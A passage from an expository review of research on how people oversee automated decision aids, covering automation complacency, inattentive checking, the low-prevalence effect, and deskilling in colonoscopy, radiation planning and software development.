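Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Other researchers have given the same simulation to people after a night awake. Its five subsystems control oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and run automatically until a fault occurs, such as a stuck or leaking valve. An alarm then lights up, and the operator must identify the fault and order the right repair. An automated aid proposes a diagnosis, which the operator can check by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs.

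Each reading stays visible for only ten seconds after a click, so the computer's log records which ones the operator opened. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. A wrong repair leaves the alarm on, so operators soon learn of their mistakes, unlike many hospital reviewers.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments. In the second, 88 engineering students first learned to find the faults unaided. The experimenters then introduced the aid, told the students it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis.

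| Correct diagnoses just before the wrong one | Had never seen the aid fail | Had seen it fail once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One earlier failure was therefore associated with a large drop in commission errors. But the counts are small. Manzey and colleagues report p < .03, while an exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.05.

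After the early failure, the students' trust ratings fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed high even as their trust returned. Over the two-hour session, they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. A reviewer who says they trust a system again may therefore still be checking it carefully, which a questionnaire about trust would not show.

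The results give much less support to the other half of the loop. Students who received 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who received 5, and they did not open fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. In the group's first experiment, students cut back over time only on readings that were useful but not necessary. They still opened about 93% of the necessary ones, so they had mostly become more efficient. On the hardest faults, though, checking also meant adjusting the system and watching what happened. Students with the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they approved it, often skipped that step.

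A two-hour session may be too short for carelessness to develop, especially when the experimenters have just told people to check. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually build up over months or years. Their experiments are better evidence that people become more careful after the system fails than that they grow careless when it keeps being right.

### How long a failure keeps people alert

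Drivers relaxed much sooner than the students did. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself while they could watch videos. On the last drive, the car twice swerved towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust fell immediately and recovered fully when the car drove normally again. They watched the road more after the failure began, but this faded just as quickly, returning to its starting level or below by the end of the drive.

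The two tasks differ in ways that could explain this. A swerve is obvious even to someone who has been watching a video, so drivers could reasonably expect to notice the next one. Operators using AutoCAMS can't tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one without checking it. Checking in AutoCAMS also took only a few clicks, and an alarm prompted it each time, whereas drivers had to stop watching their videos to check.

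*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect among people supervising an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the automatic checks failed visibly, and in two others the agent's code had a defect that the checks missed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 of these missed defects when they came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

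Chance probably accounts for much of the drop to 9%, because only six people contributed to that figure. Participants whose silent defect came before the visible failure fixed 39% of these defects, so if alertness had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that one success undoes what people learn from a failure.

In the same experiment, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants fixed 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain some of this improvement. In the second round, participants chose more relevant tests and were better at recognising what the results meant, but they did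 not check more often.

Repeated, minor interruptions may keep people alert for longer than a single failure. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, had 45 people make five simulated commutes over about two weeks. The automation drove without trouble for one group, but handed control back to the other five times per drive, with four seconds' warning. Near the end of the fifth drive, the automation failed to slow down for a construction barrier and gave no warning. Drivers who were used to handovers reacted sooner, and 4 of 23 hit the barrier or came within 1.5 seconds of it, compared with 8 of 22 in the other group.

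Nkusi and colleagues attribute the difference to the handovers. However, they ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart. The handover group also trusted the automation less before its first drive, so some of the group's caution may not have come from the handovers.

Records of everyday use cover much longer periods. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its individual steps in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. The increase in sessions without step-by-step approval could reflect the trust loop, but Anthropic interprets the figures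 as a change of strategy, from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the percentage among experienced users even if nobody changed their habits.

People who approve each step may also do so carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and suggests that such review can become habitual. Anthropic cited this figure to support removing most of the requests. Like other agreement rates, it does not measure how many bad commands users approve.

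### Looking without taking in

Counting checks can make reviewers seem more careful than they are. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students worked with an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. The readings were not hard to interpret, since 13 of 14 students working without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

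The log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. Those who rejected the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted it, while those who accepted it went through the contradictory readings at their usual pace. They still checked the readings but apparently no longer paid attention to them.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested this by stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis. They then asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not report correctly what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could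 not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway.

Four people out of five is a tiny sample, and they were questioned after they had decided. A student might have read the flow correctly, accepted the diagnosis for some other reason, and later misremembered the flow as the figure that fitted the diagnosis. The timings from the first experiment make inattention more likely, because someone who had noticed the conflict would probably have paused.

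Programmers can make a similar mistake with evidence they produce themselves. In 35 of the 71 silent-defect tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues analysed, participants obtained evidence that revealed the defect, for example by running the code on a well-chosen input. In five of those tasks, they did not realise what the evidence meant. Participants were also usually confident after missing a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

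If an employer logs which screens reviewers open, the log could show that they opened every required screen even when they took in very little. This inattention may be one reason why *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Practice can make people faster at a routine check without making them pay more attention to the result.

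### How rare errors stay hidden

A reviewer can learn from an aid's failures only by encountering some and noticing them. If an aid is wrong in 1% of cases and its errors occur independently, about 37% of reviewers (0.99¹⁰⁰) would have no errors to notice in their first 100 cases.

Their impression of the aid depends on the errors they notice, which are fewer still. With an aid of accuracy *a* and a reviewer whose catch rate is *d*, the chance of noticing no errors in *n* cases is

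(1 − (1 − *a*)*d*)ⁿ.

If the reviewer misses half of the errors, the chance that they notice none in 100 cases rises to about 61%. The table shows this chance for longer periods and a lower catch rate.

| Cases reviewed | Catches every error | Catches half | Catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 82% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 37% |

Careless checking can reinforce itself. If an aid errs in one case out of 100, a reviewer who grows careless and catches a fifth of the errors instead of half will notice an error in one case out of 500 instead of one in 200. The aid will seem more than twice as reliable, although it hasn't changed, and the reviewer will have a new reason to check less.

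Even when people check thoroughly, a run of cases without an error proves less than they might suppose. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, gives the standard rule of thumb that a worker needs about 3/*q* audited cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 300 cases. A clean run of 100 shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would need about 600 clean cases for the same confidence that the rate is below 1%. The paper also warns that timing people at work rewards over-trust, because those who skip their checks finish sooner.

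### The prevalence effect

Rarity also affects whether people notice an error in front of them. Psychologists have studied this mainly with visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. It calls the effect hard to reduce, although adding planted test cases to live work is one possible remedy.

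People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from everything else (a loss of sensitivity, in signal detection theory) or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one (a shift in criterion). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. Rare targets produced a very large shift in criterion (a standardised difference of 1.80) and no significant change in sensitivity.

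A stricter criterion for overriding an aid would lower both the reviewer's catch rate, *d*, and false override rate, *f*. This can be a sensible adjustment. In the earlier example, a reviewer with *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.02 lowered a system's accuracy from 0.99 to 0.976. If that reviewer keeps the same sensitivity but becomes strict enough to reduce *f* to 0.006, *d* falls to about 0.42 under the usual signal detection model. Final accuracy then rises to about 0.988, but the reviewer lets through about 58% of the aid's errors instead of 40%.

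Domain experience seems to offer little protection. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between the criterion shifts of novices and professionals. Immediate feedback, which usually helps people learn, was associated with a larger shift. A searcher who hears after almost every image that "nothing there" was the right answer mostly learns that targets are rare. Reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback at work, so their criterion may shift less there than many laboratory experiments suggest. Small studies also reported larger shifts than big ones, which suggests that selective publication may have inflated the average.

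Other recent work puts more weight on inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. In *No stone unturned*, people rotated virtual cubes to look for a letter T on one of the sides. They missed it more often when it was rare, though the researchers found no sign that they gave up sooner. Like the students in Berlin, they completed the steps of a full search and still missed what was there. But if lapses of attention were the whole explanation, measured sensitivity should also fall, and the pooled results of Caruso and colleagues do not show this.

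All of these experiments concern targets in a display. An aid's wrong diagnosis is less definite than such a target, and the reviewer may also find the aid's answer persuasive. Given the prevalence effect, reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but these experiments can't establish how much larger.

### When the outcomes contradict the system

People might still discover that an aid is wrong by seeing what happens after they use it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an unusually good chance to do this. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether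 the patient had recovered.

The AI's classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The correct effectiveness rating for both groups was therefore 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The physicians' average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients, which was too high, and 51 for the others, which was about right.

The physicians' own treatment decisions had made the classification look better than it was. They treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group would recover and only 48% of the second, simply because more of the first group received a drug that worked. The typhoid doctor described by Kahneman and Klein similarly produced his own evidence. To avoid the mistake, the physicians had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients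 in the other. They also had few untreated patients for comparison in the "highly sensitive" group, about three out of 30 on average.

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so its correct rating was zero for both groups. A new sample of 118 physicians rated it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. They had treated 78% of the first group and 37% of the second.

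Part of this error may have arisen because some physicians misread the question and rated how often treated patients got better, instead of how much the drug improved their chances. In both experiments, the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Misreading the question would explain why physicians rated a useless drug so highly, but not why they rated it higher for one group, since treated patients recovered equally often in both groups.

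A more basic objection is that the physicians were right to defer. They knew nothing about the disease, and clinicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. They might also have assumed that somebody had tested the AI on far more than 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot completely separate bias from reasonable deference.

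The objection is strong for the first experiment, where a typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, chance alone would often make the two recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points, so one physician's record could not rule out a moderate difference in sensitivity. The objection is weaker for the second experiment. The instructions said that the drug's effectiveness was still unproven, and the average physician left about 25 patients untreated, of whom about 18 would have recovered anyway. Trust in the classification could justify expecting the drug to work better for some patients than for others, but the recovery rate among untreated patients was strong evidence that it did little for anyone.

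## What happens to unaided skill when a system does the work

The physicians who overrated the invented drug had no knowledge with which to check the AI's classification. Experienced reviewers usually have such knowledge, but they gained it by doing the work themselves. Once an aid takes over part of that work, they practise less and may gradually lose the independent judgment that makes their review useful.

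A reviewer's catch rate depends heavily on *s*, the share of wrongly advised cases that the reviewer would have got right alone. The German dermatologists kept 86% of these right answers when the aid disagreed. If reviewers like them seldom correct a wrong first answer, each percentage point lost from *s* lowers their catch rate by almost a point. Everyday results would hardly change, because with an aid that is right 95% of the time, a 15-point fall in the catch rate lowers final accuracy by only 0.75 points. The loss of skill becomes obvious when the aid is unavailable and the reviewer has to do every case alone.

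If sound intuition comes from long practice with feedback, as Kahneman and Klein argue, an aid could weaken it by changing what people practise. In colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for polyps that might turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around anything suspicious. In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the result "skill reallocation", in which endoscopists may spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let endoscopists lose the abilities they need to work without the software.

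In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when polyp-detection software was on. They suggest that users look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. But the experiment recorded how people search with the aid, and they may search normally again without it.

### Three explanations for a fall in unaided performance

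Researchers often look for deskilling by comparing unaided results before and after an aid arrives. In colonoscopy they use the adenoma detection rate, which is the percentage of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a benign polyp that can become cancerous. Roughly,

detection rate = *p* × *u*,

where *p* is the share of patients who have an adenoma and *u* is the chance that the endoscopist finds at least one in such a patient.

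Suppose that 40% of patients have an adenoma and that the detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the share of patients with an adenoma is still 40%, endoscopists must have gone from finding one in 71% of those patients to finding one in 56%. But the detection rate would fall just as far if the endoscopists' skill were unchanged and the share of patients with an adenoma had dropped to 32%.

Even a real fall in *u* does not necessarily mean that skill has been lost. Endoscopists who are used to detection software may look less carefully when it is off, even though they could still find just as many polyps if they tried. Their attention should recover soon after they realise the software is off, whereas a lost skill should take practice to rebuild. Researchers could rule out a change in patients by testing endoscopists on the same recorded examinations before and after they start using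 the software. They could also time examinations to see whether endoscopists had started to hurry.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The figures in that example come from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the study that prompted the letters. The researchers examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced detection software in late 2021. After that, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the "off" days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change so that the doctors had time to get used to the software.

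All 19 endoscopists were experienced. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

| Unaided colonoscopies | Before the software | After the software |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient with at least one | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
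| Cancer found | 0.8% (6 patients) | 1.2% (8 patients) |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The result attracted attention because the endoscopists were very experienced and because patients are less likely to develop bowel cancer when their endoscopist has a high detection rate. In a commentary quoted by The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad of University College London called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

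### What the critics dispute

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. The later group was slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62) and included more men (45%, compared with 38%). Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences would affect the number of adenomas in opposite directions. Adjusting for them barely changed the odds ratio from its unadjusted value of 0.70.

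Unrecorded differences could matter more. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the later period, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. If those patients had less pressing reasons for a colonoscopy, they may also have had fewer adenomas. The reason for referral is missing for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones, so the records can't confirm or rule this out. Comparison clinics without the software might have shown whether detection fell that winter anyway, but the study had none.

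The examinations done with the software on give some support to this explanation. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them (186 of 734), compared with 28.4% of those done without it a few months earlier, even though a randomised trial had found that this software raises detection by about a fifth. If the endoscopists had lost only unaided skill, the software should have made up for much of the loss whenever it was on. Fewer adenomas among the patients would lower detection both with and without the software, as would a loss of attention large enough to outweigh the software's help. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

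Based on these figures, Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggested to The ASCO Post that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of detection software, because using it may already have weakened the skills of the endoscopists in the unaided groups. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether those endoscopists had ever used such software.

Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suspects workload. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, and busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because the count covers only diagnostic examinations. The clinics had room for more of those because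 screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have changed much less. The earlier counts for the four clinics were also 197, 198, 199 and 201. Such similar numbers would seldom occur by coincidence, so the total may reflect how the researchers collected records more than how busy the doctors were.

Osmani's doubt about timing is stronger. He asks whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether the doctors had just changed their habits. The study has no record of withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Zhou points out that withdrawal time can strongly affect detection. It would also have been the best available evidence on whether the endoscopists were hurrying or were looking for just as long and seeing less.

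Another criticism is that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, nearly the same proportion as the detection rate. This fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.071) because the number varies so much between patients. The figure for advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, held steady, but its confidence interval runs from a fall of about half to a rise of about half, so the study could easily have missed a fall of one-fifth.

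The number of adenomas per affected patient did not change. If endoscopists had overlooked individual adenomas at random, it should also have dropped, from 1.9 to about 1.7 by a rough calculation. The lack of change would fit a change in patients, with fewer of them having any adenomas, or endoscopists who did some whole examinations carelessly. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop to 1.7.

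The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could explain. One clinic dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, and another only from 21.7% to 20.9%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may explain the large falls at the clinics that started highest, but it does not explain why the low-scoring clinics failed to improve.

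In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. That description is fair, because although detection without the software probably did fall at these clinics, the study can't show how much of the fall the software caused. Three months is also too short for forgetting to be the most likely explanation.

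### Later colonoscopy studies

The closest thing to a replication found no lasting loss of unaided skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They compared the odds that an endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm during an examination in the last phase with the odds in the first.

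| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the conflict with the Polish result to the timing of the tests. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians did their final examinations an average of about four months after their examinations with the software. If the Polish fall was real, it may therefore have been temporary, as a fall caused by lowered attention would be.

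The Norwegian study is also weaker evidence of safety than its size suggests. Its confidence interval for experienced endoscopists extends to a fall of about five percentage points, and its estimate does not differ significantly from the Polish one. The experienced endoscopists found no more polyps with the software than without it. Some disliked its alert sound, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that others were unenthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance. If these endoscopists never came to depend on the software, removing it would have had little effect on their performance.

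A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues fits this explanation less well, because its endoscopists, like the Polish ones, did both aided and unaided examinations throughout. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by the same team, states that unaided detection did not decline, and that endoscopists with high detection rates kept their improved performance when the software was off. Pedersen and colleagues caution that people may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

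In the Japanese study, endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of unaided examinations but only 0.7% of aided ones. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggest that the software may distract people with trivial polyps. Okumura's team replies that these percentages represent 31 and 16 cancers, which averaged about 20 mm across. Software that mainly helps with small, subtle growths is unlikely to affect whether a doctor notices one of that size. Unrecorded differences between the patients are a more plausible explanation, but they would also weaken the study as evidence that skill held up.

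### Which skills fade

Casner and colleagues (2014) compared how well pilots retained hand-flying skill and the thinking skills that go with it. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, automation left hand-flying largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. It also made their minds wander more, so some of the apparent loss of thinking skill may have been inattention.

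Hand-flying skill may also decline. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation diminishes pilots' manual skills. Both findings could be true if movements that pilots have practised for years decline slowly and their reasoning declines faster. Reasoning matters more for reviewers of automated advice, because their job is mainly to notice that something is wrong and work out what to do.

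Manzey and colleagues found what looks like the reverse in their first experiment with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system. They trained 56 students to find and manage faults, and the next day the students worked unaided for 40 minutes. Three-quarters of them then worked with an aid for two hours, followed by a final 40 minutes without it. All versions of the aid diagnosed faults, but only the most automated one also controlled the affected system during the repair.

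After losing the aid, students diagnosed as many faults correctly as they had at the start, and did so faster. Students whose aid had only given diagnoses or advice also kept the oxygen level within its target range much better than in their first session, while those with the most automated aid did this slightly worse than before. The difference was statistically significant (p < .05), but the researchers obtained it by combining the two groups with less automated aids, and they call the evidence weak.

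What the students kept practising explains both results. To check the aid's diagnoses, they still had to work through the same evidence as before. Students with the most automated aid had no similar reason to practise controlling the oxygen. They fell behind the other students at this mostly because the others improved, and only slightly because they got worse themselves.

This also explains why the results for the students and the pilots differed. The students had learned to control the system only the day before and still needed practice to develop the skill. Airline pilots have usually flown by hand for many hours before they come to rely on automation, so their skill can survive some neglect. Both groups kept the skills they had practised thoroughly or were still using.

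An earlier experiment with the same simulation had the opposite result. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found that people with the most automated aid coped better when it failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that the groups in that experiment worked under different time pressure and that practice strongly affected the results. If Lorenz and colleagues' explanation is right, a highly automated aid need not erode skill as long as people keep working through the evidence themselves. Returning to manual work after a night awake is a harder test, because tired people may be less able to use skills they still have.

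### Clinicians and programmers on their own skills

Outside screening and simulators, most of the recent evidence is self-reported. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year in a North American hospital system that had adopted software for planning radiation treatment (*From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, 2026). The software proposes a dose distribution to destroy the tumour and spare healthy tissue, and clinicians adjust the plan. The 42 participants included dosimetrists (who draw up the plans), oncologists, medical physicists and administrators.

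Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But after a few months, clinicians began to say their judgment was getting worse. "My intuition is rusting," said a senior oncologist, who had once sensed immediately when something was wrong in a complex plan and now did so less often. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less skilled at planning by hand.

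Ehsan and colleagues describe "demonstrable deskilling", which goes further than their evidence. In 52 observation sessions, they saw a dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans often stop at one or two after seeing the software's proposal. That shows less effort, but she might still have been able to produce the other plans. The only test of unaided skill was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without the software. They completed it but took longer than they used to. The researchers report no times and no earlier timed exercise for comparison.

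The participants also discussed their fears in five workshops, where one person's account could shape how others saw their own experience. A dosimetrist who said she would struggle to keep up without the software may have been describing a caseload that had grown to match the software's speed. The clinicians' unease still deserves attention, because they could notice changes that the hospital's performance figures did not cover. But people judge their own skills poorly, and Ehsan and colleagues cite research in which people who were becoming dependent on AI believed they were improving.

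Some participants had started trying to maintain their unaided skill, for example by making one plan a week without the software. The study did not test whether this worked.

Programmers report a similar concern. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes the "hollow orchestrator", a developer who must still approve an AI system's code but can no longer follow it. Such developers approve more code and write less each month, while their judgment stays the same. In this account, people can fall behind without forgetting anything, because they have more work to review or the work gets harder.

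The hollow orchestrator is a concept from the researchers' earlier work, and they did not measure how many developers fit it. Their new evidence is a survey of 331 Microsoft developers in August 2026, which asked what AI let them do that they could not do before. The question invited people to describe gains, and most did. One developer worried about missing more errors as their own knowledge of the subject "gets stale", but this worry is not evidence that it has happened. The survey also would not have detected hollow orchestrators who didn't know they were hollow. Choudhuri and colleagues note that people can be wrong even about whether they got faster or slower. In one experiment they cite, developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

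### When exposure to an aid improves unaided skill

Trainees can also learn from an aid. If software marks a polyp that a trainee overlooked, the trainee immediately sees what to look for next time. Feedback this fast is hard to get otherwise, since few trainees have an experienced colleague beside them for every examination.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six Polish endoscopists, three who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. The comparison covered each endoscopist's first 1,000 independent examinations after training, all done without the software. Those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss, in 12.5% of patients, compared with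 7.1%.

The software came from the same product line as the one in the deskilling study, so the product probably does not explain the different results. The endoscopists in that study already knew how to search and could let the software do some of the searching. The trainees were still learning, and they had to complete at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. Their withdrawals did take about a minute longer, but withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations.

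Six endoscopists, three for each kind of training, are too few to show that the training caused the difference. The 6,000 patients make the estimate for each endoscopist precise, but they don't solve this problem. Even if all three software-trained endoscopists had outperformed the other three, that ranking would come up by chance one time in 20. Orzeszko and colleagues also used past records and did not assign the trainees at random, so more talented or more careful trainees may have ended up with the software.

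The inexperienced endoscopists in Norway found many more polyps while the software was on. After the researchers removed it, the endoscopists did no better than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. Most had used the software for only about 100 examinations, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

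Evidence from older technologies is mixed too. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews of classroom research, covering 79 and 54 studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which declined more steeply over three years. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do, whereas a driver following spoken directions hardly needs to think about the route. This is the same contrast as in AutoCAMS, where students kept the skills they still had to use. Margondai and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that generative AI might do more harm than calculators because it can compose an argument or a program as well as carry out the routine steps.

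### Skills that people never acquire

Deskilling studies compare people's performance with their own earlier performance, so they cannot detect when someone never learned a skill. A trainee who has always worked with an aid has no earlier unaided results for comparison. To find out whether the aid held the trainee back, researchers need to compare people who trained with it and people who trained without it, as Orzeszko and colleagues did.

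The distinction also affects who is at risk. In the radiation study, experienced clinicians seemed to know when to distrust the software, while less experienced staff sometimes felt secure even in complex cases. Ehsan and colleagues think newer dosimetrists are likely to suffer most, because they had not fully learned to plan by hand before the software arrived. Unlike someone who never learned, an expert whose skill has faded may recover it with practice and will probably remember that planning used to take more thought.

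The survey of Microsoft developers suggests that this position may become common. In 24% of answers, developers described AI helping them to work beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. One was contributing to the visible part of websites without having had time to learn the usual tools, and another was building deployment pipelines, the automated steps that put software into use, which they had previously lacked the skills to do. Some developers also said that AI helped them to learn new subjects faster, which can help them judge the next piece of work better. Developers who only accept the result remain reviewers with a low *s*.

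In the Swedish study of eardrum photographs, medical students caught errors at about half the rate of the most experienced physicians. As a rough estimate, if an aid kept trainees at the students' level, they would catch about half as many errors in similar cases as the physicians they replaced.

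## How heavy workloads weaken checking

Reviewers who have kept their skills still need time to use them. Checking a decision aid takes attention away from other work, which is often harder to neglect. Someone complains within minutes if a nurse ignores a call bell, but usually nothing happens if the nurse accepts a risk score without opening the chart, because most scores are right.

Checking a reliable aid also catches few errors for the time it takes. Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches 60% of wrong outputs. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the reviewer corrects one error for every 100 minutes of checking. If it is right 99% of the time, correcting one error takes 500 minutes. Someone with too much to do will therefore be quick to cut this checking, especially after a run of correct outputs has raised their trust.

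"Heavy workload" can mean having several tasks at once, receiving too many alerts, or watching for hours while almost nothing happens. These conditions lead to different mistakes.

### Several tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to detect.

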